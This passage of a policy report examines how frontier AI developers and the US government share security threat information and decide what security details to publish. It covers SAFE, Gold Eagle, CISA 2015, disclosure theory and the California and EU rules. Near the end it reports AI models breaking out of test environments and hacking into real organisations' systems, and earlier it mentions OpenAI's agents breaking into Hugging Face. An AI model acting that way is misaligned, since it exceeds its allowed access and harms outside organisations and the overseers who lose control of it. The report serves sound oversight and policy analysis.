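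One argument for keeping the group small is that each new member adds people who might leak a report. The Forum says companies stop sharing if they fear that what they disclose will lead to penalties or help a competitor. A jailbreak that defeats several companies' safeguards could also do harm if it reached the wrong person. But a small closed group is a poor way to warn a university that uses the same vulnerable software, so members would also need to write versions of their reports that they could pass on, as agencies do when they turn a TLP:RED briefing into a wider notice.

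### A more open alternative: SAFE

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system with much wider participation. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited comments from AI developers, cloud companies, researchers and businesses that use AI. The alliance has over 120 members (Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

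Organisations would report AI security incidents and near-misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify those affected, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice. Its reviews would cover the model and the tools, monitoring and human decisions around it. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules and example configurations that organisations could use directly.

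| | Forum's agreement | SAFE proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in 2025 and in use | Draft published in August 2026 |
| Participants | The Forum's member companies | Organisations from across the AI industry |
| What they share | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security incidents and near-misses |
| Deadlines | None published | 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report to SAFE, 30 days to publish a preliminary report |
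| Public output | General guidance | Incident reports, advice and reusable defences |

The deadlines reported by Cybersecurity Dive would be a large change from current practice, judging by the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia. But they might start only when a company discovers an incident. The 30-day report would also be subject to security, legal and investigative limits, any of which a reluctant company could cite as a reason for delay.

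The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. Pilots have an incentive to report because the American aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE could not offer companies the same incentive, because it has no regulator behind it and could not protect them from lawsuits or fines.

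Reports of near-misses could still make information sharing worthwhile. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these would be the most valuable reports. He also pointed out that the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit failures of AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue.

SAFE's biggest problem is that some important AI developers have not joined. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the proposal came out, though Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, helped write it. Victims can describe what an agent did on their networks, but only the developer has the full record of its reasoning and instructions. Without the developers, SAFE would learn much less about why incidents happen.

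Some companies may also have been wary of Nvidia's influence, since Muncaster describes the alliance as Nvidia's. According to Techzine, Nvidia has since stepped back, and the alliance has moved to the Linux Foundation so that no single vendor runs it. SAFE was still a plan at that point.

Two months before SAFE's launch, Meserole argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but his point about speed is reasonable because trust between security teams takes time to develop. His argument is weaker for organisations that cannot join any existing channel.

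### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body to set standards for the industry. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the body's name later that month and said the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now intended to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

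One proposed model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and fines violators. An AI body with similar powers could make following security advice a condition of membership, for instance by requiring controls like those in RAND's SL3 list and sending inspectors to check for them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only information sharing, and members can ignore the warnings they receive.

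But FINRA answers to a government regulator, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. A voluntary body without government oversight could not make a developer join or stop one from leaving to avoid an inspection. It would also raise antitrust concerns, because three leading companies could write security rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. The companies have not published security standards for the new body or said whether it would share threat information itself or leave that to the Forum.

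## Sharing groups convened by the US government

The Frontier Model Forum's members can compare attacks on their own systems, but they lack the intelligence that US agencies have about the attackers. The agencies share some of this intelligence with selected companies, either before publishing anything or instead of publishing, and ask those companies to report what they see.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

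CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so agencies and companies could plan for cyber attacks together and share information during them. In June 2024 the JCDC led the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an invented attack without touching real systems.

CISA gathered more than 50 AI specialists for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The participating companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and several firms that sell security for AI. The FBI, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the defence and justice departments also took part. CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta as participants, but its list was incomplete.

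The scenario was a cyber attack involving a system that uses AI. Participants worked through how each organisation would respond and what it would tell the others. CISA explains in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it wanted to capture information that conventional incidents do not involve. After an ordinary break-in, investigators mostly want network records and copies of the malware. If the attacker has manipulated an AI model, investigators may also need the prompts it received, the version running at the time and its training data.

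A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with operators of essential services that use AI. CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025.

### What the playbook asks companies to report

The voluntary checklist in CISA's playbook covers an incident from first detection to technical analysis, according to CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, an opinion piece by Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security and Cyber Command official. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* lists the main kinds of information CISA wants: malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behaviour, threat assessments, incidents and vulnerabilities.

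Suspicious behaviour is useful to report because a company often sees ambiguous signs long before it can prove an attack. Suppose a developer notices that a contractor's account has browsed the folders that hold model weights but copied nothing. The developer can't tell whether the contractor was curious or someone else had taken over the account. If the developer and two other companies report the same pattern that week, CISA can connect the cases and warn all three companies.

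The playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to control how a company's report can be shared. On a literal reading of the TLP:AMBER label, CISA could pass the report to any of the many organisations it serves that need it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would keep the report inside CISA, but the agency would need the company's permission to show it to the FBI. A company that wants help from both agencies but no wider circulation would do best to name them in the report.

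Kinch writes that Homeland Security has often taken weeks or months to pass reports from companies and local governments to its main federal partners. By then an attacker may have stopped using the network addresses in the reports. Kinch gives no figures and now works for the security company Tanium, but he has firsthand experience of the process. He also recalls that after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, many companies hesitated to share details with federal agencies because they feared penalties or leaks.

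### One-to-one partnerships with the NSA

The playbook also points companies to other channels, including ISACs and the NSA. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works with many of its partners individually. Its analysts compare foreign intelligence with what a company sees on its own network. The center also offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious domains and scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A frontier AI developer with a Pentagon contract may qualify for these services.

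A company can be more candid in a private conversation than in a group that includes its competitors. The NSA can also tailor its advice, for instance by telling one developer that a particular group is interested in its staff. But the company learns about the experience of the NSA's other partners only what the agency chooses to pass on. Outsiders learn even less, because the agency's public information sheets do not show what it has told individual companies.

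NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs the NSA's AI center, with the defence and energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Of the federal initiatives of summer 2026, this one comes closest to protecting model weights.

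### What the 2015 act protects

A company that gives an agency details of an attack may worry about lawsuits from customers, complaints from competitors and questions from regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually abbreviated "CISA 2015", addresses these worries. It is separate from the agency called CISA, which was created in 2018.

The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government and each other. Indicators include malicious network addresses, methods of attack and security vulnerabilities. Defensive measures, such as detection rules, detect or block threats. A company that follows the act's rules has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing itself, and does not break antitrust law by exchanging this information with a competitor. A company that gives information to the government does not waive legal privilege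 or trade secret protection, and agencies cannot release the information under freedom of information law. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

The act protects only sharing done for a cybersecurity purpose, so a warning that a model can help design a biological weapon would probably fall outside it. It is less clear whether the act covers warnings about distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes an action that only violates consumer terms of service. A developer could argue that creating thousands of fraudulent accounts goes well beyond that, but its lawyers can't be certain that a court would agree. This helps explain why the Forum's members still want guidance on distillation even though an antitrust exemption for sharing threat data already exists.

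### Two lapses and a deadline in December 2026

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires for the first time |
| 12 November 2025 | A spending law revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Another spending law extends it to 30 September 2026 |
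| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extends it to 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted about six weeks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives were concerned the government might be receiving less information. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing therefore regained their protection, but nobody could have guaranteed this at the time, so a cautious lawyer would have advised a client to wait.

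The main obstacle in the Senate has been Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee and wants a renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House, however, put a long-term extension in its annual defence bill. The extension would keep the act in force until 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

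However, the Senate had not begun to debate its own defence bill. A vote to start debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democrats who blocked it objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran, neither of which concerns cybersecurity. As of 23 November, the act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

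### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

Legal protection alone does not persuade organisations to share. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free service that Homeland Security built to carry out the 2015 act, shrank while the act was fully in force. A participant's software sends an indicator, such as a malicious address, to CISA, which distributes it to the other participants within minutes. Their software can then block the address without anyone reading a report.

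In September 2024, Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through AIS had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of that drop came after one major federal contributor stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. The number of participants had also fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors.

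AIS relied heavily on a few contributors, as did the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Such a group can appear to work well until one of those contributors leaves.

The 93% fall in volume may overstate the loss in value, because the inspector general had already found in 2020 that AIS indicators often lacked the context participants needed to act on them. A list of addresses may only produce false alarms if it comes without an explanation of who used them, when and for what. But poor quality also gives participants less reason to stay, and each one that leaves makes the service less useful to the rest.

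This experience weakens the strongest claims for renewing the 2015 act. The act removes a good reason for companies not to share, but they still need to receive something useful in return.

### From the AI-ISAC proposal to Gold Eagle

The AI-ISAC that the White House proposed in July 2025 does not appear to have opened by late November 2026. The government has since created a clearinghouse that does some of what the AI-ISAC was meant to do.

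President Trump ordered the creation of the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury had 30 days to form it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House announced it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

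#### What passes through it

Gold Eagle deals with software vulnerabilities, including those that advanced AI models find. These models can examine code much faster than people, so one developer may find hundreds of flaws in programs that hospitals, banks and power companies use. Several developers may also find the same flaw independently and report it to the small group of volunteers who maintain the program.

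The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks. It coordinates the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate each other's scans. It finds flaws and checks that reported ones are real. It also decides which flaws are most urgent and helps distribute the patches. For example, an AI developer might report a flaw in a program that controls water pumps. Gold Eagle would confirm the flaw, find out whether anyone else had reported it, work with the program's makers on a patch, and tell the utilities to install it before other updates.

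The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but named no member companies. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said developers of open-source AI models were taking part but did not identify them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join, and that the government had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

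Gold Eagle is a poor substitute for an ISAC if a developer wants to know who is trying to steal its weights. The executive order mentions only vulnerabilities and patches, not attackers, and puts the government in charge instead of the members. A lab still benefits indirectly, because it uses much of the same software as everyone else and an intruder could exploit flaws in that software to reach its weights.

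#### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That aim is realistic, since Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to repair a flaw and many operators already have more patches than their staff can install. A hospital may have to take a machine out of use to update it, so a list of the week's five most important flaws is more useful to it than a list of 5,000.

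Banks that submit vulnerabilities could also expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The 2015 act protects a bank from lawsuits over sharing a flaw, but not over failing to fix it. If criminals later use the flaw, the submission could help show when the bank knew about it.

National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* says the clearinghouse's core legal protections come from the 2015 act and so may be temporary. In July, several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the act. Another lapse in December would affect the new clearinghouse as well as older arrangements.

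Funding and leadership are also uncertain. The Treasury did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service. In November Trump dismissed Cairncross and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former security chief at Unilever (Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*). Davies may be just as committed to Gold Eagle, but companies that had a relationship with Cairncross's office will have to build a new one with her.

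### The unpublished framework for testing frontier models

The June order also created a process for AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA's director uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The partners use the early access to strengthen the defences of essential services. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a licence requirement for new models.

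Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor also cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the process would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones.

#### The case for secrecy

Semafor's columnist argues that the process mainly gives the government an early look at new AI abilities. An agency that learns of a new hacking ability a month early can prepare its defences, and may also find the ability useful for its own operations. It would not want to tell other countries which abilities it is looking for. Published test questions could also leak into training data, after which a high score would be weak evidence of what a model can do.

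#### The criticism

AI safety advocates object that outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good. Semafor's columnist partly agrees, noting that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. He adds that the government may not yet have developed much of a method.

The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the tests, and the order requires only the testing process to be classified. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish the rest of the framework, including how developers enter the process, who sees their models and how developers can dispute a decision. It could also explain how it chooses trusted partners. A security company with early access to a powerful model has an advantage over its competitors, and those left out cannot tell how to qualify.

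The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary process could also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot check for any of these problems without knowing the rules or who has agreed to them.

#### Protecting what developers hand over

Developers that take part may have to answer detailed questions about a model's architecture and training data. The Congressional Research Service points out that a collection of such details in federal systems could become a target. The order calls for appropriate protection against hackers and insiders, but does not specify what kind of access the government should have. Querying the model on the developer's servers would leave the weights where they are, but giving officials the weight files would create another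 copy, which RAND counts among the ways a thief could get hold of a model.

In November 2026 hackers got into some systems at the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, and Cybernews also reported intrusions at the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Officials said no classified information was taken from the CIA and ODNI system. None of the reported breaches involved Gold Eagle or developers' models, but companies will reasonably ask for evidence that their information is safer than the data those agencies lost.

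### Hersman's proposal for a threat fusion center

The government's relations with developers were already poor by the time it designed the framework. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that selected defenders could use it first. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary cooperation, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying it was based on a jailbreak that worked only in narrow cases. It restored both models on 30 June after an agreement with the government.

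*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) blames the episode partly on the lack of an established process. The two sides had no shared account of the facts and made up the rules as they went. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, which would combine information from different sources to find patterns that no single source shows.

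Government intelligence officers and company staff with security clearances would work together at the center, on systems approved for classified material. Officials could tell developers how a hostile state or terrorist group was trying to obtain a dangerous capability. Developers could then check whether users were asking their models for help with the same steps, and adjust the safeguards that detect such requests. Developers would also report suspicious use, with sensitive details removed, and the agencies could compare these reports with their own intelligence.

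Hersman wants the center to prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies and agencies already share a lot of information about hacking, because attacks are common and much of the information is unclassified. They have no comparable routine for sharing information about biological threats, where real cases are rare and the relevant intelligence is often highly classified. A developer might see a user ask a series of questions about a virus and have no way of knowing that one of them matches a weapons programme the government is watching.

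Hersman also sees an opportunity in NSPM-11, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with industry on threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and data centre security. That period ended in early October, and the agencies do not appear to have announced a fusion center. Hersman thinks the White House still treats such partnerships as separate arrangements. She wants a standing body whose staff already have clearances, because granting one can take months, which is too long in a crisis.

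Her proposal would mainly help prevent misuse of models, but the same arrangement could protect research. Officials who learn that a foreign intelligence service plans to recruit a developer's engineers could tell the company's cleared staff, including details they would have to remove from a public advisory. The company would still need an unclassified version for the engineers, most of whom would have no clearance. Developers also employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get a clearance, so some of the people best able to interpret a technical warning might never see it.

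A fusion center might have made the June dispute easier to resolve, since experts from both sides could have examined the jailbreak together before the government acted, but it would not have settled who had the final say. A developer may also hesitate to report weaknesses to officials who could use the report to withdraw its product. Hersman calls for sound governance and strong protection of civil liberties, and companies would probably also want written limits on how agencies may use the reports. The 2015 act provides some such limits for cyber threats, but it was not written for reports about biological weapons.

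## How much security detail can be published

The US government keeps its framework for testing frontier models secret, while RAND has published all 262 of its SL3 controls, which attackers can also read. The decision to publish a detail depends on whether it would help defenders more than attackers. Cryptographers have argued about this question since the nineteenth century, and their answer is still the usual starting point.

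### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 survey of military codes, *La cryptographie militaire*, sets six requirements for a cipher an army could use by telegraph. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key has to stay secret. This is a short piece of information that the sender and receiver agree on and can easily change.

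An army can't keep a cipher's design secret when thousands of soldiers use it, because the enemy will eventually capture a machine or bribe a clerk. If security depends on the key, the army can recover by issuing a new one, but if it depends on the design, the army has to replace its equipment and retrain everyone who uses it.

The same reasoning applies to model weights. Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells developers to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security. A thief who knows this still has to find one key among 2^256 (about 10^77), far more than any computer could try. A developer can therefore publish the strength of its encryption without weakening it.

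Kerckhoffs only asked designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, although people sometimes cite his principle as a reason to publish everything. A developer can follow his advice and still keep its network plans confidential, as long as leaking them would not let an intruder reach the weights.

Configurations and monitoring thresholds should also stay secret. Like keys, they are easy to change, but they are much easier to guess. Suppose an alarm goes off when someone sends more than a certain number of gigabytes out of a developer's network in a day, and the limit is between 1 and 1,000. An intruder who could test it freely would need at most ten tries, halving the range each time. In practice, a guess that is too high sets off the alarm, so keeping the limit secret makes an intruder more cautious. But an employee could reveal the limit, so the developer needs other protection too.

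### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, and other defences do rely on surprise. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain the difference in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), which contrasts two clichés, the computer experts' "no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls his model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor as high or low without numbers.

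*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) uses five factors to assess how long a hidden defence will keep surprising attackers. A decoy server labelled as a store of model weights illustrates these factors.

In a first attack, an intruder will probably open a decoy and set off an alarm, unless they know about it and avoid it. Keeping the decoy secret therefore matters a great deal. By contrast, a strong lock works about as well against a burglar who has read the manufacturer's description of it.

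**Number of attacks.** An intruder in a developer's network may get only one attempt before staff shut him out, whereas someone attacking commercial software can buy a copy and try a thousand times at home.

If staff disconnect an intruder seconds after he opens a decoy, he can guess what gave him away. He learns less if they wait a day.

**Communication between attackers.** If he tells other groups about the decoy, it stops working against them as well.

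Staff can move a decoy every week, so an intruder's information about its location goes out of date, but a developer can't change the layout of a data centre that quickly.

Secrecy therefore helps most when a defence works well the first time, faces few attacks, is easy to change, and attackers learn little from each attempt. Mass-market software usually lacks these advantages, and publication lets outside experts find its flaws. When a detail would greatly help both attackers and other defenders, Swire suggests sharing it within a limited group, as the Traffic Light Protocol's AMBER label allows.

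Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity disputed Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security do not necessarily differ. Aitel (2004) argued that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. A defender who misses an attack won't change the defence, while the attacker has learned that the defence fails. The model can accommodate this objection, but a developer using the model should assume that its own defences will adapt more slowly than it hopes.

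Delay is especially harmful when model weights are at stake. A bank that loses money to a new trick can block it and limit its losses, but a developer that discovers a weakness only through a successful theft has already lost the weights.

David Byrden raised a different objection in an email circulated by Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. He pointed out that supporters of disclosure do not want to reveal everything, so it makes little sense to ask whether disclosure as a whole helps or hurts security. A developer has to ask whether disclosing each kind of detail helps or hurts.

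### Four kinds of detail about weight protection

#### The security goal

In a security goal, a developer states which attackers it intends to stop. The European code's minimum for outside attackers who do not work for a state is a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the developer.

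A foreign intelligence service that reads this goal learns nothing about how to break in, only that it has more than the minimum resources needed, which it already knew. The public learns much more. If a model could help someone build a weapon and its developer plans to stop only ordinary criminals, officials can object before anyone steals the model. Publishing a modest goal might attract a thief who had expected stronger protection, but the benefit usually outweighs that risk.

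#### The list of controls

Attackers already expect encryption, restricted access and two-person approval, so they learn little from a general list of controls. Developers can use such a list to find measures they lack, and outside experts can point out what it omits. Appendix 4 of the European code is one example. Its controls include keeping a register of every device that stores model weights and limiting how fast data can leave through interfaces with access to the weights.

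A developer takes more risk by publishing its own progress through a list. If it names the 200 SL3 controls it has in place, anyone can work out the 62 it lacks. A safer statement would name the list, indicate whether the developer has completed it, and identify the outside body that checked.

#### The exact configuration

The configuration should stay secret. It includes software versions, alarm thresholds, the names of staff who can approve access, and which servers are decoys. An attacker who has these details can build a copy of the network and practise on it, so the real defences no longer come as a surprise. Other developers gain little from seeing the configuration because their networks are different.

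Limits that customers can test stay secret for less time. Distillers can find out by trial and error how much use triggers a block, so developers have to keep changing their thresholds even though the September advisory did not reveal them.

#### Known gaps that nobody has repaired

Unrepaired gaps are the most dangerous details to publish, because they show an attacker a way in that may work on the first attempt. Until it has a repair, the developer should tell only those who can help or who are at risk, such as the supplier of the faulty product and other companies that use it. After that, publishing the details helps everyone with a similar system.

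Secrecy also removes some of the pressure to fix flaws. Researchers who find flaws in commercial software often give the manufacturer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix them before they publish. A deadline like that won't work for weaknesses that take years to correct, such as inadequate protection against the most capable states. A developer can admit such a weakness in general terms, as part of its security goal, without describing how an attacker could reach the weights.

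### Why intelligence agencies withhold more

An intelligence agency may also withhold advice that wouldn't help attackers break in, because publishing it could reveal how the agency got the information. Suppose an agency is secretly reading a foreign hacking group's messages and learns that the group has rented a new server. Developers could safely block the server's address, but if the agency publishes it within hours, the group may realise that someone is reading its messages and change how it communicates. The agency could then lose access that took years to gain.

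In Swire's model, this secret is so valuable because people under surveillance learn little from each message they send about whether anyone is listening, so the secret can last for years. Shostack + Friends Blog notes that Swire treats surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a great deal.

An agency can sometimes protect its source by waiting until a company finds the same address in its own records and publishing it as the company's discovery. It can also hide one valuable address among many from other sources. Both methods take time, and the attacker may move to another server before the warning comes out. A developer therefore can't assume an advisory contains everything the agency knows, even facts that would be harmless in themselves.

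### What California and the European Union require

Frontier AI developers no longer decide entirely for themselves what to say about security. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a state law that requires the largest developers to publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework". The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to give the European Commission's AI Office far more information than the public sees.

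| | SB 53 | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take over 10^26 operations to train | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What the public sees | How the developer approaches protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering | A summary with a high-level description of security measures, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
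| Grounds for removing details | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | Required, as far as secrecy allows | Not required |
| Who receives the full text | No outside body routinely, but the developer must keep it for five years | The AI Office, except for what national security law forbids |

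California gives the public more help in judging a redaction. A developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, so a reader can at least tell a hidden trade secret from a hidden security measure. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates these motives because they can lead to different decisions about what to publish. For example, a company might withhold a detail that is safe to publish because a competitor could use it. But the developer can make its explanation as vague as it thinks security requires, and no official routinely compares the explanation with the original text.

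The European regulator receives much more detail. The code, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They must normally also submit a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report covers the security goal, every security measure in place, and how well those measures match recognised guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer that has replaced one of the code's listed measures with another must justify the change.

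The national security exception could become important as American agencies get more involved in protecting developers. If the NSA gave a developer classified advice and the developer acted on it, American law might prevent the developer from describing the resulting security measures to the AI Office. The AI Office would then know especially little about defenses against the most capable attackers.

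The code's publication requirement is also weaker than AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* suggests. The article presents published summaries as something companies "must" produce, but the code requires them only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so companies could argue that no summary is needed.

The two sets of rules differ most on theft. Signatories of the European code must report stolen weights within five days of learning of the theft. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or another harm serious enough to count as a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model for its own research, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

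### What Anthropic states and withholds

Anthropic is one developer that publishes some detail about its security. Its latest full account is its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has sections on the security of model weights and the limits of its internal monitoring. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also publishes a separate plan for improving its safeguards, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

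| What Anthropic states | What Anthropic withholds |
|---|---|
| It contained one security incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights | Its account of another incident |
| Its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters | Which employees and clusters are not covered |
| Its security goals and progress towards them | Parts of the roadmap that would reveal intellectual property or help attackers |
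| A selection of "notable security controls", in a February report | An entire appendix to the same report |

The details of the two incidents come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also reported embarrassing failures, as the headline suggests. The admission about monitoring shows how a company can disclose a gap in general terms. Outsiders learn that the protection is incomplete, but an intruder would still have to discover which computers are unmonitored.

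Anthropic lets its board, all its full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, read the unredacted roadmap. Because so many people can read it, the full version is unlikely to contain the company's most sensitive secrets. Wide access also makes it harder for the company to publish a false claim, because many employees could recognise it. SB 53 provides for confidential reports from employees, so one of them could alert the authorities without publishing the redacted text.

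Anthropic redacted two kinds of text from its February *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the danger that one of its models might undermine the company's work. It removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. These tests are sensible, but Anthropic applies them to itself and can change them. The August report lists changes to its policy on redaction and on the review of its reports.

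Anthropic has since made a narrower disclosure. On 30 November it delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The public therefore knows that Anthropic considers its safeguards inadequate for this model, but not how to get around them.

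### Does secrecy hide weak protection?

Developers have an incentive to hide poor security. Customers can compare two models' answers, but they can't see who has access to the weights, so a company may gain no sales from spending heavily to protect them. A company that spends little can say it is withholding details because they would help attackers, which is the same reason a company with good defences can give.

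A dispute between Anthropic and Representative Greg Casar illustrates the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and entered real organisations' systems in three cases. Casar demanded more information, then complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered (Casar, 2026). He still wanted to know which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, what kinds of tests its review of 141,006 runs had included, and whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

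Anthropic had a good reason not to answer the first question in public, since a list of the systems a compromised model could reach would help an intruder plan an attack. That reason doesn't apply to the questions about what kinds of tests it reviewed and whether it had received a warning. Answering those might have embarrassed the company or helped someone sue it, but would not have shown anyone how to break in. The question about other incidents also proved reasonable. By October, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing mentioned four models that had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

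Casar's letter shows that a developer can withhold more than security requires. It does not show that the developer protects its model weights poorly, because the incidents involved models escaping test environments, not theft. Irving's doubts about whether developers could stop a hostile state are more direct evidence of weak protection, but he did not publish a measurement either. The concern is therefore plausible but hard to test from outside, which is a good reason to give someone trustworthy access to the unpublished details.

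### Audits, confidential review and summaries

#### Independent audit

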